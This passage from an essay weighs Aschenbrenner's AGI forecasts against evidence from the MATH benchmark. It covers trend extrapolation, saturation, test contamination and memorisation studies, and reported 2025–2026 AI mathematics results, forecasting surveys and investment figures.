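Kannegieter's examples are selected too, and they describe the models of 2024, which newer models have surpassed in several respects. The arithmetic example was already weak then, because a model that can run code doesn't need to do the multiplication itself. Yang and colleagues found that wrong solutions often contained sound reasoning but incorrect calculations.

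### Straight lines and new methods

Aschenbrenner writes that taking AGI by 2027 seriously "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". MATH is an awkward example for him because a straight-line forecast failed there. Minerva scored 40 points above the line in the 2021 paper. The Hypermind crowd's forecast, which curved upwards, also failed.

One reply is that both forecasts predicted too little progress, so trend lines might tend to underestimate it. A single episode can't establish that. A method that misses by 40 points in one direction may also miss by a lot in the other, and progress on the altered images was slower than the crowd expected. Later evidence is somewhat more favorable to extrapolation. Epoch AI, a research group, found that median forecasts for several benchmarks in 2025 were mostly close to the actual results.

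Aschenbrenner's stronger reply is that the 2021 extrapolation tracked parameters when it should have tracked effective compute, which also counts better algorithms. Much of the rise in MATH scores came from new methods, which the 2021 paper had said would be necessary. He would count those methods as efficiency gains or unhobbling, so on his view the paper was right that new methods were needed and wrong only if it implied they would be hard to find.

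Converting a new method into OOMs can give almost any number. If one extends a straight line through the scores of the two larger PaLM models, matching Minerva's score without its new methods would have taken nearly nine more OOMs of parameters. A survey that Aschenbrenner cites estimates that techniques such as tools and better prompting are typically worth 5 to 30 times more compute, or 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs. The figures cover different methods and tests, but most of the gap comes from the choice of curve. Aschenbrenner says that consistent trends on benchmarks are usually "just a matter of finding the right log-log graph", but the right graph is much easier to find once the scores are known.

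Because the forecast counts new methods, it also depends on people continuing to make discoveries at the usual rate. Aschenbrenner thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who expects more than a decade of steady improvement to stop, but he takes seriously the problem that developers were running out of text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and one large collection of web pages held only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. He sees "a very real chance" of a stall if nobody finds a way around the shortage.

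Three weeks after the essay came out, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor published "AI scaling myths" in their newsletter, with the subtitle "Scaling will run out. The question is when." A commentary in Fortune (2025) compared scaling laws to Moore's law, a trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably slowed. It added that the original scaling laws describe how well models predict words, which is different from comprehension. Another objection is that if models mostly learn tasks that appear in their training data, more text stops helping once it contains no new tasks.

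Aschenbrenner expects models to get past this limit by practising, just as AlphaGo became superhuman at Go by playing millions of games against itself. Kannegieter answers that most real tasks have no signal like the clear win or loss that ends every game of Go. He notes that a talk Aschenbrenner cites on AlphaGo makes the same point.

### From exam scores to jobs

Mathematics problems with known answers are unusually well suited to this kind of practice. Yang and colleagues trained their model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets rewards for good attempts. A program compared each final answer with the correct one. The reward was σ(0.5m) + (v − 1), where m is the reward model's score and v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Correct answers therefore earned between 0 and 1 and wrong ones between −1 and 0, so a wrong answer always earned less than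 a correct one, however high its reward-model score.

Rapid progress on MATH may overstate how fast AI is improving at research, because an AI researcher deciding which experiment to run next has no answer key. In the argument's defence, parts of the job can be checked: code passes or fails its tests, and a new training method either lowers a model's error or doesn't. How far practice on those parts improves judgement on the rest is an open question that MATH scores can't settle.

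The comparison with a high-schooler has the same weakness. GPT-4 did better than most high-school students on exams, but Kannegieter points out that teenagers can do many jobs that the models of 2024 couldn't, and that they usually wouldn't invent court cases for a legal brief. A preschooler can also become a researcher after twenty years of learning, while GPT-2 had no comparable way to keep learning.

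Aschenbrenner concedes that the comparison is "highly imperfect" and attributes most of GPT-4's gaps to hobbling. That protects the claim from counterexamples, since any failure could be due to hobbling instead of missing intelligence. His forecast can still be tested, because he predicts that by the end of 2027 an AI will be able to join a company and work on a project for weeks without help.

Projects that last weeks require much more reliability than exams do. Suppose a project has 20 steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it finishes without a mistake only 12% of the time. Kannegieter argues that an AI researcher that builds on its own fabrications would soon be useless. But if the model corrects nine in ten of its errors before moving on, it succeeds 82% of the time. Aschenbrenner thought that a small amount of reinforcement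 learning might teach models to correct themselves. A MATH score can't show whether he was right, because the problems are short and an error in one doesn't affect the next.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable milestone, and that AI's effects will depend on how it spreads through society over a long period, not on sudden breakthroughs, according to the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary of their view. Aschenbrenner accepts that fields such as medicine and law could be slow to adopt AI, but he argues that AI companies could first use it to speed up their own research, without waiting for anyone else to change how they work. If he is right, slow adoption elsewhere would delay many of AI's effects but would not prevent the acceleration that most concerns him.

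## 2024 to 2026: what the high scores meant and whether forecasts caught up

In September 2024, three months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. o1 scored 94.8% on MATH with one attempt per problem, and Barnett's question later resolved at that figure. Aschenbrenner had expected the largest gain from unhobbling to come from letting models think for longer, so o1 is evidence for his view. It also brought MATH close to saturation, when scores are so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer separates models.

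### Saturation

The rise from 50.3% to 69.6% reduced the error rate by a factor of 1.6, from 49.7% to 30.4%. The rise from 69.6% to 94.8% reduced it by a factor of nearly 6, from 30.4% to 5.2%, although the two gains were similar in percentage points (19 and 25).

A common way to put such changes on one scale is to convert each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds are zero at 50% and negative below that, and they have no upper limit.

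| Period | Best reported score | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 to June 2022 | 6.9% to 50.3% | 43 | 2.6 |
| June 2022 to June 2023 | 50.3% to 69.6% | 19 | 0.8 |
| June 2023 to September 2024 | 69.6% to 94.8% | 25 | 2.1 |

A forecaster in June 2023 could have extended a straight line through the scores from March 2021 and June 2023. Plotted in percentages, the line reaches an impossible score of about 104% by September 2024. If the scores are first converted to log-odds, it reaches 94%, almost exactly o1's score.

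That success was mostly luck. A forecaster who did the same thing in June 2022, using log-odds and the two scores then available, would have predicted 89% for June 2023, but the actual score was 69.6%. Using log-odds keeps a forecast between 0% and 100%, but progress measured in log-odds can still be uneven.

Small differences between scores also mean little once models saturate a benchmark. Many researchers use a subset of 500 MATH problems, where chance typically moves a score near 95% by about a point in either direction, so a model that scores 97% may be no better than one that scores 95%. Epoch AI ran only the 1,324 level 5 problems in the test set because models had not yet saturated those, but a smaller version of o1 soon scored 94% on a sample of them.

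### Contamination and altered problems

By 2024, the MATH problems and their solutions had been on the public web for three years, and any company collecting training data could have picked them up. Aschenbrenner argued in a footnote that the tests weren't in the training data because AI companies need good measurements for their own research, though he allowed that some smaller developers might be inflating their scores.

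The worry about memorization was justified for at least one well-known family of models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off each of 500 MATH problems partway through and had models continue the text. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly (about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power) and then solved it, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

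A version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, given the first 60% of each problem, reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It also correctly answered 53.6% of the problems without seeing the full question. Llama's rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model completed the text of 20% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, but none on the 2025 AIME, which was held after the model's release.

The memorisation also misled researchers studying how to train models. Rewarding this Qwen model at random raised its MATH score, which made it look as if almost any training helped. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only rewards for correct answers gave steady gains.

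These were small models with about 7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues' much larger model belongs to the same family, so its high MATH score also deserves some suspicion. But Wu and colleagues didn't test o1 or Gemini, and Llama's results show that not every developer's models had memorised the test to this degree.

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models differently. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each of 279 level 5 problems. In the simple version, the original method still works but the answer changes. In the hard version, a small change of wording makes the original method fail.

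One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table are sitting next to one another. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations one after another, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The answer is then 1/36, because only a third of the possible orders put the middle person second. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, sometimes by treating it as the original problem and answering 1/12.

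| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

MetaMath-13B, a small open model, is an example of plain memorisation. It solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set but 5% of those from the test set, and its score fell sharply when the numbers changed. The best models did almost as well on the simple versions as on the originals, so they weren't relying only on memorised answers.

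Their drop on the hard versions is harder to interpret, because those problems really are more difficult. After reading 20 of o1-mini's mistakes, Huang and colleagues estimated that about 40% of its errors came from applying a memorised method where it no longer worked. That would be about 9 of the 21.5 percentage points it lost on the hard versions, though 20 mistakes is a small sample.

For an argument about the speed of progress, the change between models matters more than any one score. From GPT-4 Turbo to o1-mini, scores rose by 37 points on the original problems and by 44 on the hard versions. O1-mini also did better on the hard versions than GPT-4o did on the originals. Memorisation may have inflated some scores, but it can't explain a rise that was just as large on problems the models had never seen.

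The newest models in that comparison date from around the end of 2024. For later models, unsolved problems are a better check, because their answers can't be in the training data.

### From contest problems to research

When models came close to saturating MATH, their scores were weak evidence of how well they could do harder mathematics. In late 2024, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems whose answers a program can check, was 2%. OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24% that December, and by the end of 2025 it was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing full proofs for five of the six problems.

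*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the start of AI progress on unsolved problems to May 2026, when an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can develop infinite values in a finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

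In October, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical results at once, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, which is remarkable for research problems but far below the reliability that a score of 94.8% suggests.

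On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers verified it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean's standard library. Several separately written programs then checked the proof itself, including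 two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

Lean accepts a proof only if its reasoning is valid, whereas MATH grades only the final answer. But the proof is a less direct measure of AI ability than a MATH score, because a professional mathematician worked with the model and it isn't clear how much each contributed. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had also been circulating a 900-page draft proof made without AI, which others are still checking.

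Forecasters mostly expected these results later. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts about the Millennium problems, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports their median forecast as a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This happened within about a year, but the forecast wasn't clearly wrong, since it allowed for an early result.

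The superforecasters did worse. Williams reports that they gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The 10% forecast alone is weak evidence against them, but superforecasters had also been too cautious about AI and mathematics in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and this time they already knew about the Navier–Stokes result.

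People who took the rise in MATH scores as a sign that AI would soon do much harder mathematics have therefore been right. It is less clear that the rise also predicted progress in other work, since few tasks can be checked as reliably as a proof in Lean. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### The AI Digest survey

A survey of forecasts for 2025 covers a wider range of abilities. The AI Digest, a website and newsletter, collected predictions from 421 people around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI compared them with the results. The first column shows the best scores before o3.

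| Benchmark | Late 2024 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the forecasts were too low by about 7 points on average, compared with 12 in the first year of the Hypermind contest. So forecasters had improved, though they were still far off on Cybench. Many who explained their Cybench forecasts hadn't extrapolated the existing trend, or thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking.

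The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks. O3 appeared while the survey was open and raised the best score from 2% to 24%, more than half of the eventual rise. Forecasters who answered before the announcement started from a score that was out of date within weeks, while those who answered afterwards had only 17 points left to predict. As with Minerva and MATH, much of the year's progress came in one jump.

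The AI Digest had recruited the respondents mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they weren't typical forecasters. Their success may show only that people who already expected fast progress were right about 2025.

But respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate overall than those who expected them later. People with long timelines don't necessarily expect slow progress on benchmarks. Some, like Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, think benchmarks are weaker evidence of how close such machines are. Accurate forecasts of test scores can't settle that disagreement.

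Evidence from outside the tests is mixed. The forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but revenue still grew almost fivefold in a year, faster than even this group expected.

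The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures count against his claim about usefulness. They are also some evidence that AI's gains go beyond problems with an answer key, since customers pay for work they find useful. But they don't show that AI can run a research project. Even RE-Bench, a benchmark meant to measure AI research, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas real projects can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

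### How the essay's predictions stand

Aschenbrenner's forecasts of AI investment and computing power have been fairly accurate so far. His trend implied about $300 billion of AI investment in 2025. By June of that year, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone had planned about $320 billion of capital spending, though not all of it was for AI.

His trend implied clusters of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by mid-2025, but the largest known training runs used roughly 100,000 to 150,000. Rough estimates put the training compute of xAI's Grok 3 at more than twice his trend, and the training compute of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models at a third to a half of the trend. On average, these estimates are close to the growth he predicted, which was half an order of magnitude a year.

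He was too optimistic about revenue. Microsoft passed his first milestone, $10 billion a year in AI revenue, in January 2025. He expected a company to reach $100 billion by mid-2026, but in March 2026 the leading company was at about $60 billion, by one estimate.

All of these are inputs or by-products. His central prediction, AGI by the end of 2027, still has a year to run. The most direct evidence on it is METR's estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data, that by October 2026 the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-specified tasks. *爆仓的"AI股神"写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI helping with research. This large effect supports his claim that AI companies could speed up their own work first. But progress is easiest on well-specified tasks, and helping with research is still some way from AI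 doing it by itself.

Aschenbrenner has become more confident. In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*). His fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September. It is betting on Anthropic, so he stands to profit if other investors come to share his view.
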